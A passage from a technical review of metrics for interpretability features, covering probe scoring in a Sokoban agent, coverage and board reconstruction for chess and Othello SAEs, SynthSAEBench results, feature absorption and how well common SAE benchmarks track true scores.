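| Layer 1 | 0.868 | 0.937 | 0.802 | 0.885 |
| Layer 2 | 0.935 | 0.947 | 0.856 | 0.889 |
| Layer 3 | 0.874 | 0.939 | 0.852 | 0.896 |
| Raw observation | 0.254 | 0.523 | 0.226 | 0.462 |

In the last row, a probe given only the raw board gains 24 to 27 points from a larger patch, because it can compute part of the answer from nearby walls and boxes. A high score from a patch probe is therefore weaker evidence that the network has already computed the concept. Bush and colleagues also tried 5×5 and 7×7 patches. The 7×7 probe has 7,840 weights and covers most of an 8×8 board. Scores again rose much less on the network's activations than on the raw observation.

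The paper concludes that the agent stores each concept on the square it refers to. This is convincing for the second layer, where including the neighbouring squares improves the score for box pushes by about one point. But in the third layer, the gain is 6.5 points, which halves the gap to a perfect score. The F1 for pushes to the left rises from 0.81 to 0.92 there, so the neighbouring squares clearly hold useful information.

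These gains could come from displaced channels or from context, as when a planned push on the next square makes a push on this one more likely. Nine single-square probes, each using a different square of the patch, would help to separate the two explanations. If one displaced probe scored as well as the full-patch probe, the concept would be stored off-centre. Even-sized kernels can't cause a displacement in this agent, because all its kernels are 3×3 with equal padding on every side.

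Neither paper reports a patch probe for the FAR.AI agent, where offsets are common. Displaced channels may explain some of the errors in the agent's single-square probe for box directions.

### Accepting near misses

With a tolerance zone, a firing counts as correct if the concept is present on the same square or a nearby one. If the zone extends one square in every direction, the shifted target detector scores 1.

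Tolerance also raises the scores of poor detectors. Suppose a unit fires on four random squares of the 64 inner squares, which hold four targets. Its precision is 4/64, or 6%. With tolerance, a firing counts as correct anywhere in the nine-square zone centered on a target. If the zones neither overlap nor cross the edge, they cover 36 squares, so precision rises to 56%. A given target has a 46% chance of at least one firing in its zone, so F1 rises from 0.06 to about 0.51. A unit that fires on every square in every zone scores 1, the same as an exact detector.

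*Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) uses a stricter version, which widens both the predicted and the observed storms with an 11-pixel window (about 33 km) before comparing them. Its score is the same as IoU. Widening makes small objects larger, so the earlier formula applies. With a 3×3 window, a target detector that is one square off gets an F1 of 2/3, and one that is three squares off gets 0.

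The fractions skill score, which Antonio analyses, compares averages instead. Let $f_s$ be the share of squares in a window around square $s$ where the unit fires, and $x_s$ the share where the concept is present. The score is

$$\mathrm{FSS} = \frac{2\sum_s f_s x_s}{\sum_s f_s^2 + \sum_s x_s^2}.$$

With a window of one square, this score equals F1. With a 3×3 window, the detector that is one square off gets 0.67, and the unit that fires on all nine squares around each target gets 0.26. Plain F1 reverses their order, giving them 0 and 0.20. The windowed score therefore gives partial credit to a detector that is slightly off, but still scores an imprecise unit lower.

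Random firing can still get a high value on this score when the board is small. Ignoring the edges, the unit with four random firings would get just under 0.5, so any tolerant score needs a random baseline next to it. Antonio found that the score tends to rise when a forecast predicts an event too often, so he recommends setting thresholds so that the event is predicted as often as it occurs. For a unit, that means choosing the firing threshold so that the unit fires as often as the concept is present. He also found that the score still favours overly smooth forecasts, though less than the other neighbourhood score he tested.

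Another option is to count recall once per region instead of once per square, and still count every firing for precision. A path of five squares then counts as found if the unit fires on any of them. This suits units that mark only the beginning or end of a path. It doesn't help with a single-square target, because a firing next to the target is still outside the region. It also favours long regions, because a unit that fires at random on 4% of squares would fire at least once in a 20-square region 56% of the time.

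### Displacement in time

A unit can also fire too early or too late. If a concept stays true for $d$ steps and the unit switches on and off one step late, its F1 is $(d-1)/d$, as with objects on the board. If a box stays on its target for 20 steps, the unit's F1 is 0.95. In Othello, "this tile has just flipped" usually holds for a single move, so a detector that is one move late would score close to 0.

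Plans may have no single correct delay. In the follow-up, the short-term and long-term channels predict movements well over different ranges of steps, and the next-action channels do so only for the next step. Scoring all of them on the next step would give the long-term channels low scores even though they predict later moves well.

A channel's classification therefore depends on which delays the researcher tests. The automatic method in the follow-up labels a channel long-term if the channel predicts a movement 50 steps ahead better than a movement on the next step. It found five long-term channels in the original agent, while the researchers had marked eight by hand.

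Timing also matters within a single step. The automatic method reads the channels for the next action at the agent's square after the second of the network's three passes, and all other channels after the third. A plan can also take several steps to form. When Bush and colleagues forced their agent to wait five steps before moving, the macro F1 of its plan rose in every layer over those 15 passes. The labels for future moves apply from the first step, so a unit can score poorly at the start of a level because the plan isn't finished.

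When an object moves, a delay can look like a shift on the board. A channel that marks where the agent was one step ago fires one square behind it, for example on the left when the agent moves right. An offset that changes with the direction of travel therefore suggests a delay, or a concept such as "the square the agent will enter next". Targets never move, so a delay can't explain channel 17's offset.

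## Coverage and board reconstruction in chess and Othello models

The Sokoban comparison scored one hand-picked SAE feature per concept. An SAE contains hundreds or thousands of features, so comparing training methods requires a score for the whole set. Karvonen and colleagues proposed two such scores. Coverage is the best F1 that any single feature achieves for a concept, averaged over a list of concepts. Board reconstruction measures how accurately all the active features together predict the positions of the pieces.

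More than 500 SAEs were trained on Othello-GPT and more than 500 on the chess model, using activations after the sixth of eight layers. In chess, the highest coverage was 0.48 and the highest reconstruction score was 0.85. The gap is large because many features represent several pieces at once.

### The concept lists

The main list has one concept for each kind of piece on each square, which gives 768 concepts in chess and 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 in Othello. Features tend to distinguish "mine" from "yours" rather than white from black, so Karvonen and colleagues read the chess activations only at the full stop before White's move, as in "2.Nf3". At that point, "mine" always means White. This also avoids half-written moves such as "Nf", which don't correspond to a definite board.

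A second list, for chess only, contains 140 concepts that matter for choosing a move. Twelve describe the whole position, such as whether the player is in check or whether a piece is pinned. The other 128 cover, for each square, whether the opponent threatens it and whether the player can legally move there. Othello has no such list because its model learned from random legal moves, which involve no strategy.

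### How coverage works

SAE features differ widely in scale, so a single activation value would be a poor firing threshold for all of them. Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction $t$ of each feature's own maximum:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $f_i^{\max}$ is the largest activation of feature $i$ in a big sample. If that maximum is 5 and $t$ is 0.1, the feature counts as "on" above 0.5. For a list of concepts $G$, coverage is then

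$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_t \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

The values of $t$ run from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the best is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The matching rule takes the best feature for each concept, so one feature can be matched to several concepts. Coverage is 1 only if every concept has a feature that detects it perfectly.

### How board reconstruction works

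Reconstruction makes the weaker assumption that a feature is useful if its firing reliably implies something about the board, even if the feature doesn't fire in most of the positions where that thing is true. Using 1,000 games, the procedure labels each feature with every concept for which its precision is at least 0.95, so a feature can have several labels or none. For example, one feature in the slides by Karvonen and colleagues represents a black queen on d5 and a white pawn on d4.

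On 1,000 other games, the procedure predicts that a piece is present whenever at least one feature with that label fires:

$$P_g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ for any feature } i \text{ labelled } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Board reconstruction predicts that a concept is present when any feature in that concept's group is active. F1 then measures how well the predicted boards match the real ones on new games. A group can accumulate false alarms even when each of its features is precise, and these false alarms lower the F1 score.

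Coverage and board reconstruction scores can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that there are four possible pieces, every position contains exactly two of them, and the SAE has one feature for each pair.

| Position | White pawn e4 | White knight f3 | Black pawn e5 | Black knight c6 | Active feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | | | A |
| 2 | yes | | yes | | B |
| 3 | yes | | | yes | C |
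| 4 | | yes | yes | | D |
| 5 | | yes | | yes | E |
| 6 | | | yes | yes | F |

The white pawn is on e4 in three positions. Feature A fires in one of them and nowhere else, so it has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. No other feature has a higher F1 for the pawn, and the best F1 for each of the other three pieces is also 0.5, so coverage is 0.5. Reconstruction is perfect because A implies both the pawn on e4 and the knight on f3, and each of the other features likewise identifies both pieces in the position where it fires.

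A seventh feature that fires in every position would carry no information, but its F1 would be 0.67 for every piece, so adding it would raise coverage to 0.67. Reconstruction would stay at 1 because the feature's precision of 0.5 is too low for it to get any labels.

### The results

The table gives the best scores for pieces on squares. The bottom row is for SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on networks with the same architecture but random weights.

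| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Reconstruction scores for the random networks are close to zero, so the trained networks' features must reflect something those networks learned about the board. The probes can read almost all of the board from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues infer from the gap between probes and SAEs that the SAEs lose some of this information. They may be right, but part of the gap could come from the reconstruction rule, which ignores how strongly a feature fires and discards every feature with precision below 0.95. They acknowledge that a different rule could give qualitatively different results.

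Coverage for Othello is harder to interpret because the random network already reaches 0.27. The board fills from 4 discs to 64, so about 34 squares are occupied on average. A typical "mine" or "yours" concept is thus true about 27% of the time, and a feature that always fired would have an average F1 of about 0.4. In chess, a given kind of piece is rarely on a given square, so the same feature would score only a few hundredths.

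### Scores for individual chess concepts

The average for chess combines concepts with very different scores. The table shows nine concepts from the strategic list, with coverage on a random network in the last column.

| Concept | Probe | Reconstruction | Coverage | Coverage, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| *En passant* capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
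| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Opponent threatens the square | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Player can move to the square | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

*En passant*, a pawn capture that is legal for only one move, is the most convincing case. It is rare, and the SAE on the trained network has a feature that detects it well, while no feature from the random network detects it nearly as well.

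"Player has a queen" scores even higher, at 0.96, but the random network scores 0.93. Players usually still have their queens early in a game, so a feature that tracks the move number can score well without any information about the pieces.

For "player can give check", coverage is 0.54, compared with 0.52 for the random network. A feature that always fires would also get an F1 of 0.52 if the concept were true in 35% of positions. Coverage is lower for forks, at 0.38, but the fork feature improves far more on its random baseline. Features that always fire don't inflate reconstruction in the same way, and the reconstruction score for "player can give check" is only 0.27 because few features reach the required precision. The probe scores 0.93, so the activations contain the information even though no single feature captures it well.

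This breakdown also includes pieces on squares, with a reconstruction score of 0.67 and coverage of 0.41. Both are lower than the 0.85 and 0.48 in the main results, although both tables describe the best SAEs for the same chess model. It is therefore safer to compare concepts within the breakdown than to compare its figures with the main results.

The perfect score for check has a different weakness. Chess notation marks check with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+", so a feature can match the concept by tracking that character. Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 features that the earlier work identified as perfect classifiers for check. When they deleted the plus sign from the move and left the rest of the game unchanged, almost none of the 30 fired, even though the player was still in check.

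Normal game transcripts can't reveal this problem, because the plus sign and the check always occur together. Comparison with a random network doesn't reveal it either, because the plus sign is several characters back by the time the activations are read, and a random network retains too little information about it for even a probe to detect.

Kutasov and Steinberg also found that many features respond only to a particular kind of check, such as one from a knight. Such a feature can have perfect precision for "check" while missing most checks. A collection of these features can produce a reconstruction score of 1.00, but a coverage of 1.00 requires a single feature that detects every kind of check.

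### Dictionary size

Before these metrics, researchers mostly compared SAEs by L0 and by how well the network performs when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. Karvonen and colleagues measured the second as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's normal prediction error, $H^*$ its error with the SAE's output inserted, and $H_0$ its error with the activations set to zero. A perfect reconstruction gives 1.

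The SAEs had either 4,096 or 8,192 features. At the same L0, both sizes recovered about the same loss, so doubling the number of features brought no benefit by these older measures. But the larger SAEs scored higher on both coverage and board reconstruction. This can happen because loss recovered depends only on the sum of the active features' contributions, not on how the SAE divides that sum among features. A larger SAE can give more pieces or combinations of pieces their own features.

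A larger SAE also has more chances for a lucky match, but this is unlikely to explain the improvement, except perhaps for the rarest concepts. For features that fire at random, the normal approximation used earlier implies that luck contributes only about 4% more with 8,192 features than with 4,096.

The evidence on training methods is less clear. Karvonen and colleagues introduced p-annealing, which replaces the usual penalty on the sum of activations with

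$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)^p$$

and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. As $p$ falls, the penalty comes closer to counting the active features. They compared it with gated SAEs, which decide whether a feature is on separately from how strongly it fires and need 50% more computation. SAEs trained with p-annealing had consistently higher coverage than standard ones. Against gated SAEs, the paper describes them in one place as on par and in another as clearly better on the new metrics, so any difference is probably small.

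### Choices that affect the scores

The coverage formula takes the maximum over $t$ inside the sum, so each concept gets its own threshold. The accompanying text instead describes trying each threshold for the whole SAE and keeping the best average. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) reused the evaluation code on Othello-GPT in *From States to Dynamics* and wrote the formula with a single threshold for all concepts.

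The published formula for reconstruction has the same ambiguity, with a larger potential effect, because it allows a separate threshold for every board. Suppose one threshold gives F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.6 on two boards and another gives 0.7 and 0.8. Either threshold averages 0.75, but choosing the better one for each board gives 0.85. That choice requires knowing the correct board, so no one could make it when reconstructing an unknown board. Cao and colleagues instead compute one F1 over all squares of all boards. They also require a feature to reach the 0.95 precision on at least ten positions, which excludes labels based on one or two chance activations.

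Coverage is defined without separate test games, so the same data can be used to choose the best feature and to score it. With a thousand games, this matters little for common concepts but could inflate the scores of rare ones. Reporting the best of several hundred SAEs also inflates the main results, and the best SAE for coverage may not be the best for reconstruction.

Karvonen and colleagues do not score empty squares. For chess, they also ignore pieces still on their starting squares, because early in a game, when most pieces haven't moved, a feature that tracks the position in the text can predict much of the board. An SAE trained after the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.52 with the starting pieces included and 0.01 without them.

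Leaving squares out can also lower coverage if the average still includes concepts that can no longer score. Cao and colleagues point out that the evaluation code divides the Othello total by 192 (three states for each of 64 squares), although only the 128 disc concepts can score above zero. Coverage is therefore capped at 128/192, or 0.667. If the published Othello figures have this cap, multiplying them by 1.5 corrects them, raising the trained network from 0.52 to 0.78 and the random one from 0.27 to 0.41. The corrected random score is close to the estimate of 0.4 for a feature that always fires, which makes the correction plausible. The correction would also close more than half of the gap between coverage and reconstruction in Othello.

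In chess, 64 of the 768 concepts have no positive cases left. A pawn can never stand on the first or last rank, which rules out 32, and ignoring starting squares removes another 32. If these count as zeros in the average, coverage cannot exceed 0.92.

Cao and colleagues found that the Othello games released with the evaluation code are in alphabetical order and cut off at 45 megabytes. As a result, one of the four equivalent opening moves begins only 11% of the games instead of 25%. All the games are legal, but squares that should be equivalent by symmetry can get different scores. Changing the random seed doesn't give an independent test, because the standard loading procedure still draws from the same small part of the file.

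People chose both lists of concepts, so a feature for something on neither list doesn't raise the score. The main list is also based on the assumption that single pieces are the right units. If the network stores common groups of pieces together, an SAE that recovers those groups exactly will have low coverage, so it isn't clear that a coverage of 1 is the right target.

### Later uses of the metrics

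In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained chess transformers of different widths and measured the coverage of the network's own neurons in the sixth layer's MLP. A network with 8,192 neurons in that layer reached 0.53. A network with 2,048 neurons, combined with an SAE of 4,096 features, reached 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters. Making the neurons fire less often also usually raised coverage, although the sparsest networks did not always score highest.

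Yang and colleagues conclude that wide, sparse networks can be easier to interpret than narrower ones with an SAE added. But their wide network has twice as many units as the SAE, and the SAE results above show that coverage rises with the number of units. An SAE with 8,192 features would make the comparison fairer.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used both metrics to test a new design on the chess model. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested sets of features, and each smaller set must also reconstruct the activations on its own. It performed about as well as four other designs up to an L0 of about 150, and slightly worse at higher L0. The best scores of all five designs were similar. The paper suggests that an L0 of 150 is already high for activations with only 512 dimensions, and it bases its main conclusions on a language model.

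Cao and colleagues found much larger differences between designs. They compared one SAE of each of eight kinds on Othello-GPT, all with an L0 near 219, and reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. This may be compatible with the Matryoshka result, because an L0 of 219 is well above the range in which the chess SAEs performed alike, and matching every design to that value can put some of them far from their best setting. The eight SAEs also differed in how the researchers scaled the activations before training. A ranking of designs by these metrics may therefore hold only at the L0 where it was measured.

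## Scores when the true features are known by construction

Low coverage in chess may reflect a poor list of concepts rather than a poor SAE. In synthetic data the list is complete, so a low score must come from the SAE or the scoring method. Knowing the true features also lets researchers check whether F1 rises as an SAE's features get closer to them.

### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

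SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 true features, each a random direction in 768 dimensions. For each activation vector, a program chooses the active features and their strengths in three steps, then adds up the directions:

1. It decides at random which features are on. The most common feature has a 40% chance and the rarest 0.05%. The draws are slightly correlated.
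2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. Each tree has one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature can be on only if its parent is on, and at most one child of each parent can be on at a time.
3. It gives each active feature a strength, which averages 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest. A child tends to be stronger when its parent is stronger.

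The SAE receives only the sum. The directions overlap because 768 dimensions have room for only 768 perpendicular ones. Cosine similarity measures this overlap and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 features, a quarter of the number of true features, because they expect SAEs for language models to be too small as well. The 4,096 most common true features account for about 25 of the 34 that are active at a time.

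### Scoring directions and scoring firing

The benchmark has one score for an SAE's directions and another for its firing. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. The Hungarian algorithm pairs SAE features with true features one-to-one, and the score is the average similarity of the $M$ pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j^\top d_i|,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of SAE feature $j$ and $d_i$ that of true feature $i$, both of length 1.

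The reported F1 is the average over all SAE features, each matched to the true feature with the most similar direction. Matching by direction avoids most of the inflation by chance that comes from picking the highest of many F1 scores.

Unlike coverage, this average leaves out true features that have no match. An SAE with 4,096 features could score 1 and still miss three quarters of the true features. It could also score well with many copies of the same few features, so the benchmark separately reports how many different true features the SAE features match.

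The two scores can disagree because an SAE's encoder determines when a feature fires, while its decoder holds the feature's direction.

### Results by SAE design

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starting points for each value. Two of them, the standard and Matryoshka designs, also appear in the chess studies. The other three are:

- **BatchTopK**, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so that some inputs can have more active features than others.
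- **JumpReLU**, in which each feature has its own learned cut-off.
- **Matching pursuit**, which picks features one at a time. After each pick, it subtracts that feature's contribution and looks for the best match to the remainder.

The table shows averages that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published in the benchmark's documentation.

| Design | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | MCC at L0 = 25 | Variance explained at L0 = 25 |
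|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| Standard | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

The standard deviation of F1 between runs was below 0.005 for every design, so chance can't explain the large differences.

Matching pursuit reconstructs the activations best but has the lowest F1, so choosing among these designs by reconstruction would select the one whose features are the worst detectors. Matryoshka SAEs have the highest F1 but reconstruct worse than every design except the standard one.

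To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the true directions overlap more. Matching pursuit then explained more of the variance, though its F1 and MCC fell, while the other designs explained less. They conclude that matching pursuit exploits the overlap. After it picks the first few features, much of what is left to reconstruct may be a by-product of overlapping directions, and adding a feature that fits this remainder improves the reconstruction even if the matching true feature is inactive.

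### Closing the gap to probes

No SAE in the original experiments had an F1 above about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common true features, averaged 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gap to the SAE designs, but part of it may come from the thresholds, because they tuned each probe's threshold to maximize its F1 on separate data and used a threshold of zero for every SAE feature.

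*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes how Chanin asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to improve the benchmark scores of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In about two days, with occasional hints, Claude raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97. One of its changes was an encoder that computes a code, measures what the reconstruction missed, and corrects the code once. With more than three corrections, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well, much as matching pursuit does.

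A commenter on the post reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method. After encoding, the method switches off every active feature not needed for the reconstruction, which removes about a third of the active features. This doesn't change the feature directions, so unnecessary activations probably caused much of the earlier shortfall in F1.

MCC rose less, from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin also trained a decoder on perfect firings for 4,096 features, and it reached only about 0.87, probably because the decoder has to compensate for the 12,288 features it lacks, which pulls its directions away from the true ones. An MCC of 0.79 is therefore closer to the practical maximum than a comparison with a perfect score of 1 suggests.

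### The trade-off set by L0

L0 limits precision and recall directly. Suppose that each SAE feature corresponds to a different one of the 4,096 most common true features, of which 25 are on at a time. If 15 SAE features fire, at most 15 of those 25 can be hits. If 45 fire, at least 20 must be false alarms. Pooling the counts over all features gives these upper limits:

| L0 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
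|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 45 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The benchmark averages the F1 of individual features, so these limits may not hold exactly for its scores. The scores still follow the same pattern, with recall rising and precision falling as L0 increases.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) plotted F1 and MCC against L0. F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for Matryoshka SAEs and generally fell over the whole range for the other designs. MCC stayed level or rose gently, because extra firings don't affect it as long as the directions remain good. The best L0 therefore depends on which score the researcher uses.

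The same trade-off appears in language models. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested it with a concept that a program can label exactly, the first letter of a word or word fragment. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they trained a probe and selected the SAE feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe.

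These features had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though no SAE matched the probes. The results varied from letter to letter, so Chanin and colleagues caution against treating these L0 values as optimal.

### Feature absorption

Low recall is only partly due to a low limit on active features. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a feature that seems to detect words starting with S has an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", where a feature specific to that word fires instead. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one's direction.

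Absorption appeared in a toy experiment with four perpendicular true features and an SAE with four features. The first true feature, the parent, was on in 25% of samples, and each of the others was on in 5%. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features, the child, could be on only if the parent was on, the SAE feature for the parent fired only when the child was absent.

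The parent's SAE feature therefore fires in 20% of samples instead of 25%, which gives it a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. Recall falls further if a parent has several children. For example, if four children that never overlap each account for a fifth of the parent's cases, full absorption leaves the parent's SAE feature with a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $d_p$ be the parent's direction and $d_c$ the child's, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full. The decoder direction for the child becomes $d_c + \delta d_p$. When both true features are on with strength 1, the parent's SAE feature needs an activation of only $1-\delta$, and the reconstruction is still perfect:

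$$(1-\delta)\,d_p + (d_c + \delta\, d_p) = d_p + d_c.$$

The average sum of activations, which the penalty acts on, is then

$$0.05\,(2-\delta) + 0.20.$$

The sparsity penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Many SAEs require every decoder direction to have length 1, which raises the child's activation to about 1.41. The penalty is then 0.27, which is still lower than without absorption. Absorption also reduces the number of active features from two to one, and Chanin and colleagues observed it in top-k designs too. Absorption may be why BatchTopK and JumpReLU do better on SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 20 than at 25. If specific features replace some general ones, fewer than 25 correct firings remain, and false positives fill the other places.

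Under absorption, the SAE feature for the child fires exactly when the child is on, so its F1 for the child is 1. But its direction lies halfway between child and parent, with a similarity of 0.71 to each. If the direction shifted slightly toward the parent, the benchmark's matching rule would pair the feature with the parent, and its F1 would drop to 0.33.

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength, the parent's SAE feature sometimes fired weakly alongside the child. With both true features at a strength of 1, the parent's SAE feature had an activation of 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the parent was on alone. With the parent at 0.75, it didn't fire at all. At a firing threshold of zero, 0.22 still counts as a hit, so recall doesn't reflect most of the change. At a threshold of 0.3, it would count as a miss.

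In the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption was more common at low L0 and in SAEs with more features. Absorption is another possible cause of the missed left moves in Sokoban.

### Good reconstruction from wrong features

Setting L0 too low can distort the directions an SAE learns as well as reduce recall. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used 50 perpendicular true features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active at a time and random correlations between them. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every true feature. At an L0 of 18, many SAE features were still correct, but at an L0 of 5, every SAE feature contained parts of several true ones.

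An SAE built from the true directions and limited to five active features had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features. Mixing true features lowers the error because those that tend to occur together can share one SAE feature, so fewer SAE features need to be active. Comparing reconstruction at low L0 would therefore lead researchers to reject a training method that produced perfect features.

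A smaller experiment isolated the effect using five true features, with two on at a time. The SAE was correct at an L0 of 2, but lowering L0 to 1.8 mixed the features, even though training started from the correct solution. Features that tended to occur together gained part of each other's direction, and features that tended to exclude each other gained a negative part.

Korznikov and colleagues found a more severe failure with the correct L0. They generated activations from 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, both matching the data. They counted a true feature as recovered if its direction had a similarity above 0.8 to that of some SAE feature, and did not score which samples the features fired on. All true features were equally common in one version of the data, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16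 to one in 316,000.

| Version | Variance explained | Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Recovered by top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | About 0.67 for the first three | Almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) | 99.9% |
| Different frequencies | About 0.71 | 7–9% | 43% |

The near-perfect result for top-k shows that the true features could be recovered. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that fixing the number of active features per input allows fewer alternative solutions. BatchTopK differs from top-k mainly in sharing its limit across a batch, so the size of the gap between their scores is surprising.

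In the version with different frequencies, the share of features recovered understates how well the SAEs would do on typical samples, because they recovered mainly the most common features. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, the 7–9% would account for 50–59% of all firings, and the 43% that top-k recovered would account for nearly 99%. This understatement doesn't arise in the equal-frequency version, where three of the four designs explained two thirds of the variance with directions that were almost entirely wrong.

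### Checking common benchmarks against the true scores

Researchers can't compute MCC or F1 over all true features for a language model, so they use substitutes. Chanin tested three from SAEBench, a widely used collection, on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench data. The SAEs covered the five designs at seven L0 values each. The three benchmarks work as follows:

- **Sparse probing** trains a probe on the few SAE features most informative about a concept and measures its accuracy.
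- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the SAE features that matter most to a probe for one concept and checks whether this harms that probe more than probes for related concepts.
- **Spurious correlation removal** trains a probe on data in which two concepts always occur together. It then removes SAE features for the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

The table gives the benchmark's rank correlation with each true score. A value of 1 means the benchmark and the true score rank the SAEs in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

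| Benchmark | SAE features used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single true features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single true features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

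None of the three tracks F1 well. Chanin counts agreement with either true score as a success. By that standard sparse probing is the most dependable, and he advises against using the other two. With ten features removed, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and firings, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Sparse probing fails to detect false alarms for two reasons. The probe learns its own threshold, so weak extra firings have little effect on its accuracy. The test data also contain equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so they don't show how many false alarms a rare feature would produce. With 16 SAE features per probe, probes on nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single true features, even though the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

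Sparse probing's agreement with MCC is also indirect, because probing never uses the decoder directions. When Chanin shuffled these directions in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857. Sparse probing can therefore track MCC only when SAEs whose latents fire more accurately also have better decoder directions.

The correlations also depend on the synthetic data. For spurious correlation removal with ten features, the correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the true features were on or how much their strengths varied. Each variant included only five trained SAEs, so these values are imprecise, but the benchmark can't be relied on to rank SAEs.

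### What the synthetic data assume

In all these experiments, activations are sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume. Some concepts in real networks may instead need several dimensions or lie along a curve. Even if the assumption is right, nobody knows how many features a language model has, how common they are or how they depend on each other, so SynthSAEBench's settings for these are guesses.

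The guesses can change the ranking of designs. Standard SAEs had the lowest MCC in the main results but the highest when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary much more. F1 fell for every design in that test because weak firings became hard to distinguish from overlap between directions.

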